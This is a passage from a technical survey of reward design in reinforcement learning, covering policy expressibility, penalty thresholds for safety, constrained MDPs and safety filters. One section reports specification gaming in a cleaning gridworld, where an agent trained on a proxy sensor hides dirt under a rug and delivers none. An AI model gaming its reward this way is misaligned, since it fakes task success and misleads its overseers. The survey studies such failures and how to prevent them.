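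1. For each permitted policy, list the forbidden policies that differ from it in exactly one state. Abel and colleagues call these the fringe.
2. Compute the visit counts of every permitted policy and every fringe policy.
3. Require all permitted policies to have the same value, and require this value to exceed that of each fringe policy by at least ε.
4. Choose the rewards that make ε as large as possible. If the largest ε is above zero, these rewards express the task. Otherwise, no reward does.

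(The rewards need an upper and a lower limit, since otherwise multiplying them all by ten would make ε ten times larger.)

In the two-junction example, the fringe consists of LL and RR. LR beats LL by at least ε only if turning right at the second junction is worth at least ε more than turning left. LR beats RR by at least ε only if turning left at the first junction is worth at least ε more than turning right. Changing from RL to LR makes both improvements, so LR is better than RL by at least 2ε. But LR and RL must be equally good, so the programme can't find an ε above zero, and no suitable reward exists.

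The fringe makes the method practical by reducing the number of inequalities in the programme. Booth and colleagues' food-and-water grid has 64 states and six actions, so a single permitted policy has 64 × 5 = 320 neighbours. The programme therefore needs 320 inequalities instead of one for every other policy.

The other forbidden policies can safely be ignored because any policy that isn't optimal can be improved by changing its action in one state at a time. If we improve a permitted policy this way, we never leave the permitted set, because the first step out would land on the fringe, where every policy is worse. The process therefore ends at a permitted optimum. If we instead start from a forbidden policy and improve it until we reach that optimum, the last forbidden policy along the way is in the fringe and is at least as good as the starting point. Every permitted policy is better than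 every policy in the fringe, so it is also better than the starting point.

The running time is polynomial in the size of the environment and the number of policies on the list, but the list can be enormous. If the designer of the 64-state grid forbids one action in one state and permits everything else, the list contains more than 10^49 policies. A complete ordering of the policies is just as long.

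The method also assumes that a reward can be any number. Abel and colleagues show that if rewards can take only finitely many values, such as 0 and 1, finding a reward that satisfies a list of comparisons between policies is NP-hard. No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

To find out how often tasks are expressible, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of policies for each of many settings and ran the programme on them. Most of their environments had four states and three actions, which allow 81 deterministic policies. In nearly all settings, some sets were inexpressible. The share of expressible sets was higher under the looser version, and it fell as the sets grew or their policies became less alike. The last trend fits the junction example, since permitted policies that differ in several states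 produce more unwanted combinations. Designers don't choose permitted policies at random, so these shares don't estimate how often a real design would fail.

A second experiment used a well-known textbook grid with a goal cell and a fire cell, where the agent slips sideways on 35% of its moves. The permitted set contained two very cautious policies, which move in a safe direction when next to the fire and rely on slipping to make progress. A standard algorithm trained on the reward from the linear programme quickly learned one of the permitted policies. The usual reward for this grid, +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, led to slightly different policies, even though most people would probably consider it a sensible description of the task. Abel and colleagues say only that the two rewards express different objectives, and don't claim that either is better.

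### Changing an existing reward as little as possible

Often the designer knows which actions are unacceptable in which states, but not which acceptable policy is best. A list of allowed actions for each state avoids the problem at the junctions, because permission in one state never depends on the choice made in another. If every state has at least one allowed action, a reward of 0 for allowed actions and −1 for forbidden ones makes a policy optimal exactly when it takes only allowed actions in the states it reaches. But this reward gives the agent no reason to do anything useful, so the delivery robot could stay in the depot forever.

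Banihashem, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design*, therefore start from an existing reward that describes the task and look for a small change that rules out the forbidden actions. They measure a policy by its score, which is its value multiplied by 1 − γ. They call a deterministic policy near-optimal if its score is less than ε below the best. With R₀ for the original reward and R for the new one, the problem is to choose R so as to

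minimise ‖R − R₀‖ − λ × (the lowest original score of any near-optimal policy),

subject to the condition that every policy that is near-optimal under R is permitted.

The first term measures the size of the change as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the individual rewards. In the second term, weighted by λ, good performance on the original task counts in the designer's favour. This term uses the lowest score among the near-optimal policies because the designer doesn't control which one the agent adopts. A policy is permitted if it takes only allowed actions in the states it visits.

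For example, suppose the original reward is the delivery robot's proxy, which gives 10 for the main road and 9.8 for the forbidden school yard. Suppose also that ε is 0.5 and only the size of the change matters (λ = 0). The gap between the two routes has to grow from 0.2 to 0.5. Lowering the school yard's reward by 0.3 would be a change of size 0.3. Raising the main road to 10.15 and lowering the school yard to 9.65 is a smaller change, of size about 0.21.

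The problem of finding a small change to the reward comes from research on paying people or firms to change their behaviour, where larger incentives cost more money, and on attackers who want to tamper with rewards unnoticed. These reasons may not apply to a designer who writes the reward from scratch, but a small change also preserves most of the original reward's information about the task. However, the size of the change is a poor measure of how much the incentives have changed. The potential shaping in the two-state example changed the reward by about 6.8 but left the ranking of policies intact.

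### Why the cheapest change is hard to find

If the designer wants one target policy to be the only near-optimal behaviour, Banihashem and colleagues can efficiently find a reward that achieves this with close to the smallest possible change to the original reward. In each state that the target policy visits, its action must be better than every alternative by a sufficient margin. These requirements are linear in the rewards and the state values, so standard optimisation methods apply.

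The hard part is choosing which permitted policy to make optimal. With three allowed actions in each of 20 states, there are about 3.5 billion permitted policies, and the reward change needed to favour an action in one state depends on which states the policy visits next. Banihashem and colleagues prove that finding the smallest change is NP-hard, even if performance on the original task doesn't matter. The proof uses the classic problem of choosing from a given collection of three-item groups so that every item belongs to exactly one chosen group.

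It is also NP-hard to find an approximate solution whose cost is guaranteed to be within a factor of √((|S| · |A|)^(1−p)) of the minimum, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions and p is any constant between 0 and 1. For 100 states and four actions, this factor approaches 20 as p approaches 0. The theorem concerns the worst cases as environments grow, so a particular environment of that size may be much easier. The problem is hard only because the designer wants to change the reward at low cost. Otherwise, the designer could pick any permitted policy and use the single-policy construction with a large enough penalty.

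The problem is easy when the agent's actions don't affect which states come next, because the designer can treat each state separately. The best target in each state is the allowed action with the highest original reward. The designer raises that action's reward and lowers any other reward above a certain threshold, as in the delivery example.

For the general case, Banihashem and colleagues replace the original problem with a surrogate. The designer chooses a permitted target policy together with the reward, and every near-optimal policy must take the same actions as the target in the states the target visits. Any solution to the surrogate also meets the original condition, but it may change the reward more than necessary. Suppose the back road delivered 9.9 parcels instead of 6. Solving the original problem would leave its reward unchanged, because the back road is permitted. Solving the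 surrogate would also widen the gap between the back road and the main road, which raises the cost from about 0.21 to 0.29.

The surrogate is still NP-hard, but it lends itself better to search and analysis. Its best solution is worse than the original problem's by at most

(ε / μ_min) × √(|S| · |A|).

Here μ_min is the smallest share of discounted visits that any deterministic policy makes to a state it reaches. This bound can be too loose to be useful. With a discount factor of 0.9, a state that a policy visits only once, after 20 steps, has a share of about 0.012. If that is μ_min, ε is 0.1, and there are 100 states and four actions, the bound is about 165, more than three times the largest reward in any of the paper's experiments.

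Two further results bound the total sacrifice, which is the size of the change plus λ times the loss in original score. The first uses Δ, the gap in original score between the best policy overall and the best permitted one. The sacrifice is at least (λ + (1 − γ)/2) × Δ and at most (λ + 1/μ_min) × Δ plus the expression above. So if the rules exclude much better policies, no choice of reward can make the sacrifice small. With λ = 1 and the other figures as before, the two multipliers are 1.05 and about 83, so the bounds are too far apart to estimate the sacrifice closely. The second result replaces Δ with the largest loss from a single action under the permitted policy that minimises this loss. Its upper multiplier is λ + √|S|, or 11 for 100 states, which doesn't grow when some states are rarely visited, though the added expression still does.

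In practice, Banihashem and colleagues use a local search. It starts from the best permitted policy and estimates the objective value of making that policy optimal. It then forbids one of the policy's actions, finds the best policy that remains, and keeps the new policy if its estimated objective value is lower. The search must end because each accepted step shrinks the permitted set. The result is never worse than the starting point, but the search may miss the best solution.

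They tested the search in three small simulated environments, with λ = 1 and ε = 0.1. The table gives the value of the surrogate's objective for three choices of target policy, and lower values are better.

| Environment | Best permitted policy | Smallest single-action loss | Local search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path beside a cliff | 1.59 | 3.93 | 1.59 |
| Goal reached by an action that an attacker could hijack | 14.96 | 5.00 | 3.82 |
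| Shortcut across protected grass | 9.46 | 17.26 | 7.92 |

In the second environment, the forbidden goal had a reward of 50 and the two permitted goals had rewards of 10 and 5. The search made the goal with a reward of 5 optimal because this took a smaller change to the reward function. A designer who cares more about performance than about the size of the change would need a larger λ to avoid such results.

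### What the margin buys and what the designer must know

The margin ε protects against an agent that stops slightly short of the optimum or picks the worst of several tied policies. The guarantee covers only deterministic policies, so it doesn't rule out a stochastic policy that occasionally crosses the school yard. It also doesn't cover an agent that falls short by more than ε, and for a large problem the designer rarely knows how far a trained policy is from the optimum.

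Enforcing a margin requires the largest changes to the reward in states that the agent seldom visits. If a state accounts for 1% of the discounted visits, choosing the forbidden action there lowers the score by only a hundredth of the amount by which that action is worse than the allowed one. To lower the score by 0.5, the forbidden action has to be worse by 50. A penalty that looks large on its own may therefore still be too small.

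Both the linear programme and the surrogate's solution require the transition probabilities, which the designer needs to calculate how often each policy visits each state. A reward that is correct in one environment can fail in another. Abel and colleagues give an example with two environments in which the same two actions have opposite effects. The permitted behaviour in the first environment is to reach one state and stay there, but the same actions lead to the other state in the second. A reward that depends only on the state has to favour a different state in each environment, so it cannot work in both.

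This example relies on rewards that depend only on the state. A reward of 0 for the permitted actions and −1 for the others would work in both environments, because it doesn't depend on where the actions lead. Abel and colleagues suspect that similar conflicts exist for rewards that depend on actions, but they don't prove it. They show that a designer who can list the possible environments can combine the constraints from all of them into one linear programme, which finds a common reward if there is one.

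The designer also has to decide which actions to forbid in every state, including states that nobody expects the agent to reach, although this takes much less work than listing policies. If the designer of a racing game forgets to forbid circling for power-ups, the optimisation treats circling as permitted and may even select it as the easiest policy to encourage. The local search also needs a table of all the states and actions, and Banihashem and colleagues leave environments too large for such a table to future work.

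## How large a penalty must be to keep optimal policies safe

Deciding which actions to forbid in every state takes a lot of work. Designers often list a few outcomes that must never happen instead, such as a delivery robot hitting a child, and subtract a penalty from the reward whenever one occurs. They usually guess the size of the penalty. If it is too small, the optimal policy may still lead to one of these outcomes because other rewards outweigh the penalty. If it is needlessly large, training can take longer.

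### States from which failure is certain

A penalty has to influence the agent well before the failure occurs. For example, once a robot is driving towards a crossing too fast to stop, it can no longer prevent a collision. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) handles such cases with the viability kernel, the set of states from which at least one policy avoids failure forever. A policy is safe if it never leaves this set, because every policy eventually fails outside it.

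An agent that starts inside the kernel of a deterministic environment can be given either of two problems. In the constrained problem, it must find the policy with the highest value among the safe ones. In the penalised problem, it can choose any policy but loses p points on reaching a failure state, which ends the task. A safe policy never pays the penalty, so its value does not depend on p, whereas the value of a policy that fails drops steadily as p increases. Once p is so large that leaving the kernel is always worse than staying, every optimal policy in the penalised problem is safe and also solves the constrained problem.

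Massiani and colleagues prove that a finite penalty is enough to keep optimal policies safe if failure always follows within some fixed number of steps, T, after the agent leaves the kernel. Without such a limit, the agent might delay failure until discounting made the penalty negligible. Any larger penalty also works. Unlike most weights in a reward function, it cannot distort the task by being too high, because no optimal policy ever incurs it.

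### Calculating the threshold

The proof compares the best that can happen after leaving the kernel with the worst that can happen inside it. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, every reward is between 0 and 1, the worst safe situation has value 0, and failure follows within 10 steps. The agent can earn at most 1 for the step that takes it out of the kernel and at most 1 in each of the next 11 states, including the failure state, for a discounted total of at most 7.18. The penalty p arrives 11 steps after the departure, so its weight is 0.9^11, or about 0.314. Leaving is never worthwhile if p is above 7.18 / 0.314, which is about 22.9.

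The general threshold is

p* = [R_out × (1 − γ^(T+1)) / (1 − γ) + (R_leave − R_stay) / γ − V_min] / γ^T.

Here R_out is the highest reward in any state outside the kernel, R_leave is the highest reward for an action that does not lead into the kernel, and R_stay is the lowest reward for an action that does. V_min is the value of the best safe policy from the worst starting state in the kernel. In the example, R_out and R_leave are 1, and R_stay and V_min are 0. If failure can take up to 50 steps instead of 10, the threshold rises from about 23 to about 2,150, because the agent heavily discounts anything that far ahead.

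Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, derived a similar bound, also for deterministic environments. In their version the agent remains in the failure state for ever and loses C points at every step, and C must exceed

(r_max − r_min) / γ^H − r_max,

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest rewards and H is the longest time to failure. Losing C at every step is equivalent to a single penalty of C / (1 − γ), which is the figure in the last column of the table.

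| Discount factor | Longest time to failure | Massiani and colleagues | Thomas and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 22.9 | 18.7 |
| 0.9 | 50 steps | 2,147 | 1,930 |
| 0.99 | 10 steps | 12.7 | 10.6 |
| 0.99 | 50 steps | 68.0 | 65.3 |

Most of the difference between the columns comes from how Thomas and colleagues count steps. They define H as the number of steps from a doomed state to the failure, but in their proof they start counting one step earlier, at the action that leads to the doomed state. Their bound therefore seems slightly too low. Adding the missing step raises the first figure from 18.7 to 21.9, and the remaining difference of 1 is the reward that Massiani and colleagues allow in the failure state.

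Thomas and colleagues used their bound in a training method. The agent learns a model of its environment, predicts 10 steps ahead and receives the penalty for predicted failures, so it can learn from failures without experiencing them. On four simulated robots, this led to fewer actual failures than several other methods, with comparable performance. Their formal guarantee requires the agent to assume the worst next state possible under its model. In the experiments, they averaged over the model's predictions instead, which worked better, probably because constantly assuming the worst discouraged exploration.

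### What makes the threshold rise

In the table, a more far-sighted agent needs a smaller penalty, but this can reverse when staying safe loses points. If safe behaviour can lose 1 point per step for ever, V_min is −10 with a discount factor of 0.9 and −100 with a discount factor of 0.99. The threshold for failures within 10 steps is then about 55 at 0.9 and 124 at 0.99, because the more far-sighted agent gives more weight to the long series of losses that a failure would end.

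The formula gives a penalty that is always large enough, but a smaller one may also work. In one of Massiani and colleagues' examples, however, the formula gives the exact threshold. A robot on a shelf loses 1 point per unit of time until it reaches the far end, but earns 1 point per unit of time while falling off the near end, and breaks when it lands. With the settings in their main plot, the required penalty is 4.4 if the fall lasts one unit of time and about 295 if it lasts five.

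In another example, a satellite has to hold a certain distance from a planet without crashing or drifting out of radio range. If the reward is 1 for being at rest at the right distance and 0 otherwise, any positive penalty for failure is enough, because a satellite that can no longer avoid failure can't get any reward. If the reward is for being near the right distance at any speed, the penalty has to be 111, since a satellite can get the reward while passing through too fast to recover. If the designer instead subtracts reward for high speed and fuel use, the penalty has to be 136.

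Massiani and colleagues advise that if one event makes a later one inevitable, the designer should penalise the earlier event. In the first example, penalising an event that occurs within 10 steps, instead of a later failure that may take 50, would reduce the necessary penalty from about 2,150 to 23. But the designer has to be able to detect the earlier event, and the boundary of the viability kernel is rarely known accurately.

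The theorem applies only to optimal policies, and a nearly optimal policy can still fail. With a discount factor of 0.9, rewards between 0 and 1 and a penalty of 100, a robot that behaves perfectly for 100 steps and then fails loses less than 0.003 of value. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether a finite penalty is enough when a neural network estimates the values. Lowering the network's estimate for a doomed state can also change its estimates for safe states, but the proof relies on the two being independent.

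### Environments with an element of chance

In many environments, no policy can rule out failure. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, therefore call a policy safe if it minimises the probability of ending in an unsafe state from every starting point. They consider undiscounted tasks that end when the agent reaches either a safe goal or an unsafe state. They propose a threshold, the Minmax penalty, for the reward in unsafe states. If that reward is below the threshold, every optimal policy is safe, whatever the rewards for the rest of the task.

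They calculate it from two properties of the environment. The diameter, D, is the longest expected time until the task ends, over all starting states and all policies that are certain to finish. The controllability, C, measures how much the choice of policy affects safety. For each pair of different policies, one finds the state in which their probabilities of ending safely differ most, and C is the smallest of these differences over all pairs. If task rewards lie between R_min and R_max, the Minmax penalty is

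(R_min − R_max) × D / C,

or R_min if that is lower. The idea is that a riskier policy can collect at most (R_max − R_min) × D more task reward than a safe one, and it raises the probability of failure by at least C in some state. If the penalty multiplied by C is larger than the possible gain, the extra risk is never worthwhile.

Their example is a chain walk with four states. From the start, one action leads to an intermediate state one step from the goal, and the other leads directly to an unsafe state. Every step gives a reward of −1. If entering the unsafe state also gives only −1, the optimal policy goes there at once, because the task then ends after one step instead of two. The safe route totals −2, so the reward for entering the unsafe state must be below −2. The formula gives the same bound, with a diameter of 2 and a controllability of 1.

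In the noisy version, each action at the start has the other's effect with probability p, and the agent stays in the intermediate state with probability p at each step. The table compares the Minmax penalty with the threshold calculated from the values of both policies.

| p | Controllability | Minmax penalty | Threshold for this task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −2 | −2 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | −2.5 | −2.11 |
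| 0.25 | 0.5 | −4 | −2.33 |

### Is the Minmax penalty exact?

Nangue Tasse and colleagues claimed in 2023 that, for all task rewards, every optimal policy is safe if the reward for unsafe states is below the Minmax penalty and unsafe if it is above. The second half of this claim is too strong. With p = 0.25, a reward of −3 is above the Minmax penalty of −4, yet the optimal policy takes the safe route. Even without noise, if both steps of the safe route had a reward of 0, a reward of −1 for entering the unsafe state would be enough to make the optimal policy safe. The claim also conflicts with one of their own experiments, in which a smaller penalty that ignored the diameter still produced safe optimal policies when p was close to 0.5.

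The definition of controllability causes a different problem. If two different policies are equally safe in every state, their difference is 0, so C is 0 and the formula divides by zero. The theorem assumes that C is positive, which excludes such environments, but they are very common. A delivery robot with two harmless routes is an example. Strictly, the chain walk is another, because both actions have the same effect in the intermediate state, so two policies that differ only there are equally safe. Nangue Tasse and colleagues avoid this by counting only the two "relevant" policies. A natural fix is to ignore pairs of equally safe policies and take the smallest difference among the rest. The argument that a sufficiently severe penalty makes every optimal policy safe still works with this change.

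Nangue Tasse and colleagues later corrected the claim of exactness on a 2024 poster. They define the Minmax penalty as the smallest penalty that makes optimal policies safe regardless of task rewards. They now use diameter and controllability only to bound it from below and above, and they state that estimating it accurately is NP-hard. They still assume a controllable environment without redefining the term, so they do not resolve the problem of equally safe policies.

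### Learning the penalty during training

Calculating the diameter and controllability would require knowing how every policy behaves, so Nangue Tasse and colleagues estimate the penalty from quantities that many training algorithms already track. The agent records the lowest and highest values it has estimated for any state. When it enters an unsafe state, its reward is the lowest estimate minus the highest or the lowest reward seen so far, whichever is lower. The difference between the estimates replaces (R_min − R_max) × D, and the method treats controllability as 1, which is correct only in the simplest environments.

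Noise makes the necessary penalty larger, and the rule partly adapts to this. Each accidental failure lowers the agent's value estimates, which increases the next penalty, but the rule sets no limit on this growth. If the agent keeps visiting a state from which failure is certain, the estimate for that state falls towards the current penalty, and the penalty can then increase again. Larger penalties err on the side of safety but may slow learning.

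One experiment used a small grid with a pool of lava, where a random action replaced the agent's choice on a quarter of its moves. Weak fixed penalties led to unsafe policies, while strong ones slowed learning. The learned penalty was a reasonable compromise. In a harder simulation, a robot had to reach a goal without touching hazards. Robots trained with standard constrained algorithms still collided with hazards fairly often, even with the collision limit set to zero. The learned penalty greatly reduced collisions, but the robot also earned less task reward.

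The latest version of this work, *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026), sets the penalty using only the difference between the lowest and highest estimates. The researchers emphasise that the method works with any reinforcement learning algorithm and has no extra settings to tune. They report that agents learned safe policies in complex simulations with continuous movement. The abstract presents the penalty as a practical rule and does not claim it is an exact threshold.

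### When a small risk is acceptable

Minimising the probability of failure can be much too strict. If every delivery carries a tiny risk of an accident and staying in the depot carries none, the only safe policy by Nangue Tasse and colleagues' definition is to stay in the depot. A firm would normally accept some risk, up to a limit. The usual model for this is a constrained MDP, in which the agent maximises reward subject to limits on separately defined costs.

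Massiani and colleagues show that a penalty cannot reliably enforce such a limit. In their example, the agent either stays where it is and earns nothing or takes an option that earns 1 point and leads to failure. The discount factor is 0.1. The point and the failure both come one step later, so if the agent takes the risky option with probability θ, its expected reward and its discounted risk are both 0.1θ. The risk limit is 0.01, so the best permitted choice is θ = 0.1. (Their calculation treats this as a single choice.)

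In the penalised version, the penalty p comes one step after the failure and has a weight of 0.01. The value is therefore 0.1θ − 0.01pθ, or 0.1θ(1 − 0.1p).

| Penalty | Optimal θ | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10 | 1 | The risk is ten times the limit |
| Exactly 10 | Anything from 0 to 1 | Some optimal policies break the limit and others are too cautious |
| Above 10 | 0 | The agent respects the limit but earns none of the permitted reward |

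A penalty above 10 keeps every optimal policy within the limit, but no penalty makes every optimal policy both respect the limit and earn as much as the limit allows. This is because value is linear in θ, so an intermediate θ can be optimal only if all values of θ tie. The theory of constrained MDPs guarantees that with the right penalty, here 10, at least one optimal policy solves the constrained problem, but training may not find it. A limit on risk is a simple case of a goal with several objectives, which a single reward often cannot express.

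When the limit is zero, this difficulty disappears, because the best safe policy never needs to mix safe and unsafe actions. The two problems then have the same solutions, as long as the environment is deterministic and the penalty is above the threshold.

### Penalties, constraints and filters

Nangue Tasse and colleagues argue that improving the reward is better than adding a constraint, because a constraint also requires a cost function, which may be just as hard to get right. They also object that researchers usually test constrained algorithms with generous limits, such as a total cost of 25, and that these algorithms fail to minimise the chance of an accident. Massiani and colleagues point to a benchmark on which penalty methods satisfied the constraints and outperformed a well-known constrained algorithm.

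The main argument for constraints is that the designer can state the acceptable risk directly. With a penalty, the designer has to work out what size keeps the risk acceptable, and that size depends on the task rewards, the discount factor and the time to failure. Changing any of these can make an adequate penalty too small.

In practice, penalties and constraints differ less than the dispute suggests. Many constrained algorithms are Lagrangian methods, which subtract a weighted cost from the reward and adjust the weight during training, so in effect they search for a penalty. Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Novel Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Formulations*, complain that these methods require intricate reward engineering and tuning, and that hard constraints often make the agent perform worse. *MOPA*, a method from 2022, uses a version of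 the task that ends early and has the same optimal values as the constrained one. Ending the task deters an agent only if it expects to gain by continuing. In the chain walk, the early end made the unsafe state attractive.

A safety filter leaves the reward unchanged and overrides any action that would make the agent unsafe. Unlike a penalty, it can prevent failures during training. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning Under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) prove that filtering need not worsen the agent's final performance, as critics have assumed it does. They treat the filter as part of the environment, so the agent faces an ordinary task in which every action is safe. Standard algorithms then converge as usual, and the optimal policy does as well in the long run as the best safe policy without a filter. In their simulations, the agents never failed during training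 and eventually matched or outperformed unfiltered agents.

The result depends on a filter that *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, describes as idealised because it prevents all unsafe actions while restricting the agent as little as possible. In a deterministic environment, such a filter must block exactly the actions that lead out of the viability kernel. Penalties require less knowledge, since the designer needs only a limit on the time to failure and can set the penalty higher than necessary. Massiani and colleagues' work also suggests a way to combine the two approaches. If every task reward is zero and failure has any positive penalty, the optimal value is negative in doomed states and zero inside the kernel. A designer who can compute these values can use them to build a filter for other tasks.

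### The list of failures

All these methods require someone to specify what counts as a failure. Thomas and colleagues assume an engineer supplies the set of unsafe states, and the other penalty, constraint and filter results start from a similar list. If the list omits the school yard, penalising the listed failures will not keep the delivery robot out of it, however large the penalty.

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) tests a penalty in an environment where the designer knows every failure. A cleaning robot moves around a 25-cell grid with dirt in four cells. It can carry dirt to a bin, one load at a time, or cover it with a rug. The proxy reward comes from a cheap sensor that counts cells without visible dirt, while the true reward counts loads delivered to the bin. An agent trained on the proxy covered two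 patches of dirt and delivered nothing.

Osei then added a cost of 1 for each covering and for still carrying a load at the end of the episode. In this grid, the total gain in proxy reward equals the number of deliveries plus the total cost. A hard limit on the cost would therefore guarantee a minimum number of deliveries for any given proxy score. Osei did not train an agent with such a limit, but instead subtracted twice the cost from the reward. This is a fixed penalty, although the title calls the method constrained reinforcement learning.

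The agent trained with the penalty stopped covering dirt and delivered two of the four loads. This is only modest evidence for the penalty, because Osei tested a single layout and also gave this agent more training and demonstrations of honest cleaning. Osei reports that the agent abandoned no dirt, but the accounts show a cost of 1 with no covering, so it finished with an undelivered load. The first agent's figures also disagree, since its final sensor score implies three cleared cells but the accounts list two.

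Discounting weakens this penalty, as it does in Massiani and colleagues' formula. The robot earns 1 point as soon as it picks up dirt, but the penalty of 2 for not delivering it comes at the end of the episode. With Osei's discount factor of 0.95, a penalty 30 steps away is multiplied by about 0.21, so the 2 points count for only about 0.43 at pickup. Picking up dirt is therefore worthwhile even if the robot has no prospect of delivering it, and the penalty would have to be about 4.7 to prevent this. Osei attributes the unfinished work to inefficient movement near the edges of the grid, and the experiment does not show whether the weak penalty contributed.

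The cost function worked as well as it did because it covered both ways to cheat in this small world. A real cleaning robot might also push dirt under furniture or block the sensor. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, propose a method that does not require listing such tricks. The true rewards are between 0 and 1, but the agent initially believes that a very large negative reward is also possible. Once it is used to high rewards, it avoids unfamiliar schemes that might plausibly lead to the negative one. If its predicted value falls below a fixed threshold, a safe mentor takes over, so the designer needs a mentor who can be trusted to act safely. The agent's caution applies to novel schemes, so it may offer little protection against a harmful habit the agent has already found rewarding.

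## Goals that no reward on states and actions can express

The results on penalties assume that after a failure, either the task ends or the agent stays in the failure state for ever. When an agent can recover from some failures but not others, there may be no penalty that works.

### Few bad events or none

*Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent, such as a robot, that chooses once between two ways of reaching a goal. The first always passes through a bad state, such as bumping into a table, before reaching the goal. The second usually avoids bad states, but with probability p the robot slips into a different one and stays there for ever. The designer wants to maximise the chance of reaching the goal without entering any bad state. That chance is 0 for the first way and 1 − p for the second, so the second is better whenever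 p is below 1.

Suppose the reward is 1 for reaching the goal and −r for each step in a bad state, with a discount factor of 0.8. The bad states are one step away and the goal is two, so the values are

first way: 0.64 − 0.8r

second way: 0.64(1 − p) − 4pr.

The 4 is the sum 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + … over the endless stay. If p is 0.1, the second way has the higher value when r is above 0.16. If p is 0.3, the expected penalty is 0.8r for the first way and 1.2r for the second, and the second also reaches the goal less often. Raising r then widens the gap, and no r gives the second way the higher value when p is 0.2 or more.

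A penalty makes the agent reduce the expected discounted number of steps in bad states, so the agent prefers one certain bump to a 30% chance of being stuck for ever. But the designer wanted to maximise the chance of no bad event at all, and a certain bump is the worst possible result because it makes that chance zero.

A designer who knew the layout could solve the problem by penalising only the first bad state. Littman and colleagues gave all bad states the same reward because they wanted a specification that works in any environment. Their example is therefore consistent with the earlier result that every deterministic policy is optimal under some reward, but the designer has to find a new reward for each environment.

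### Several objectives, risk and possibility

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) applies a stricter standard, requiring a reward to rank all policies as the designer does, because training often stops short of the optimum. It shows that Markov rewards cannot meet this standard for most goals of three common kinds.

In a multi-objective task, the agent has several reward functions, and a rule ranks policies by their values under each. Skalse and Abate prove that a single reward can reproduce the ranking only if a weighted sum of the separate rewards does. This is because the single reward's value must depend only on the values under the separate rewards and, since value is linear in the visit counts, it must be a weighted sum of them. The theorem resembles one that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 about combining individual preferences into group preferences.

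For example, suppose the delivery robot can serve either the north or the south of a town and delivers 10 parcels wherever it goes. The designer judges a policy by the average number of parcels the worse-served district receives. Always going north and always going south both score 0, while choosing by coin toss scores 5. Under any weighted sum, the value of the coin toss is exactly halfway between the values of the other two policies, so it can never be strictly best.

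Sometimes a single reward makes the right policy optimal but ranks other policies incorrectly. Suppose the robot has two harmless routes, which deliver 6 and 2 parcels, and a dangerous one that delivers 10. The designer ranks policies by safety first and compares parcels only between equally safe policies. With a penalty of 1,000 for the dangerous route, the 6-parcel route is optimal. But a policy that takes the dangerous route one day in a thousand and the 6-parcel route otherwise has a value of about 5.0, so it ranks above the harmless 2-parcel route, which the designer prefers. A larger penalty corrects this case, but the same error remains for policies that take the dangerous route even less often.

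In a risk-sensitive task, the designer might prefer a certain 5 points to a 50% chance of 11, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists model this with a utility that grows more slowly as the total rises, such as the square root of the total. The certain 5 points have a utility of about 2.24 and the gamble about 1.66. For a single gamble, the designer could replace each reward with its square root.

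This stops working when winnings add up. Suppose an agent may win 9 points at one step and 16 at a later one, both in discounted terms. The utilities are 0 for winning neither, 3 for the first alone, 4 for the second alone and 5 for both. If the later state doesn't record the earlier win, a Markov reward must satisfy

total for both + total for neither = total for the first + total for the second,

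but 5 + 0 is not 3 + 4. Skalse and Abate prove the general result for discount factors of at least 0.5. If two Markov rewards put all conceivable trajectories in the same order, their totals differ only by a positive scale factor and a constant. The usual risk-averse utilities are therefore out of reach. In a particular environment whose states record the past, the restriction can disappear, but a reward that relies on this may fail elsewhere.

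Skalse and Abate call a task modal if the reward depends on what the agent could do, as in "always be able to return to the start". Formally, a modal reward depends on the state, the action and the environment's transition probabilities. For each environment, some ordinary reward on states and actions gives the same ranking of policies, but no single ordinary reward does so in every environment unless the modal reward's dependence on the transition probabilities never affects the ranking.

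Suppose a robot earns 0.5 for entering a storeroom but loses 1 if it can't get out. Entering and staying is worth 0.5 if the door opens from both sides and −0.5 if it locks, while waiting outside is worth 0. A robot that enters and stays goes through the same states and actions whether or not the door locks, so a reward on states and actions gives both cases the same value and is wrong in one of them.

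Modal goals could help when an agent trains in an imperfect simulation. An agent that avoids states from which an accident is possible has more room for error than one that avoids only the accident. A designer with an accurate model could identify and penalise the unsafe states. Skalse and Abate consider this laborious and contrary to the purpose of reinforcement learning, which should work in unknown environments.

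### The reward hypothesis

These examples conflict with the reward hypothesis, Richard Sutton's 2004 claim that we can think of any goal or purpose as maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly which goals the hypothesis covers. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between probability distributions over histories, where a history is a finite sequence of observations and actions. If the discount factor can vary between 0 and 1 from step to step, a Markov reward can express a goal if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms.

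| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Completeness | For any A and B, one is at least as good as the other |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C |
| Independence | Mixing A and B in the same proportion with any C does not change which is preferred |
| Continuity | If B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step t before A and B multiplies the strength of the preference by γ(t) |

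The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice. If they hold, there is a utility u for whole histories such that the preferred distribution is the one with the higher expected utility. A reward that depends on the whole history could then express the goal if it equalled the change in u at each step.

The fifth axiom removes the need to look back. In terms of utility, it requires

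u(t followed by A) − u(t followed by B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)].

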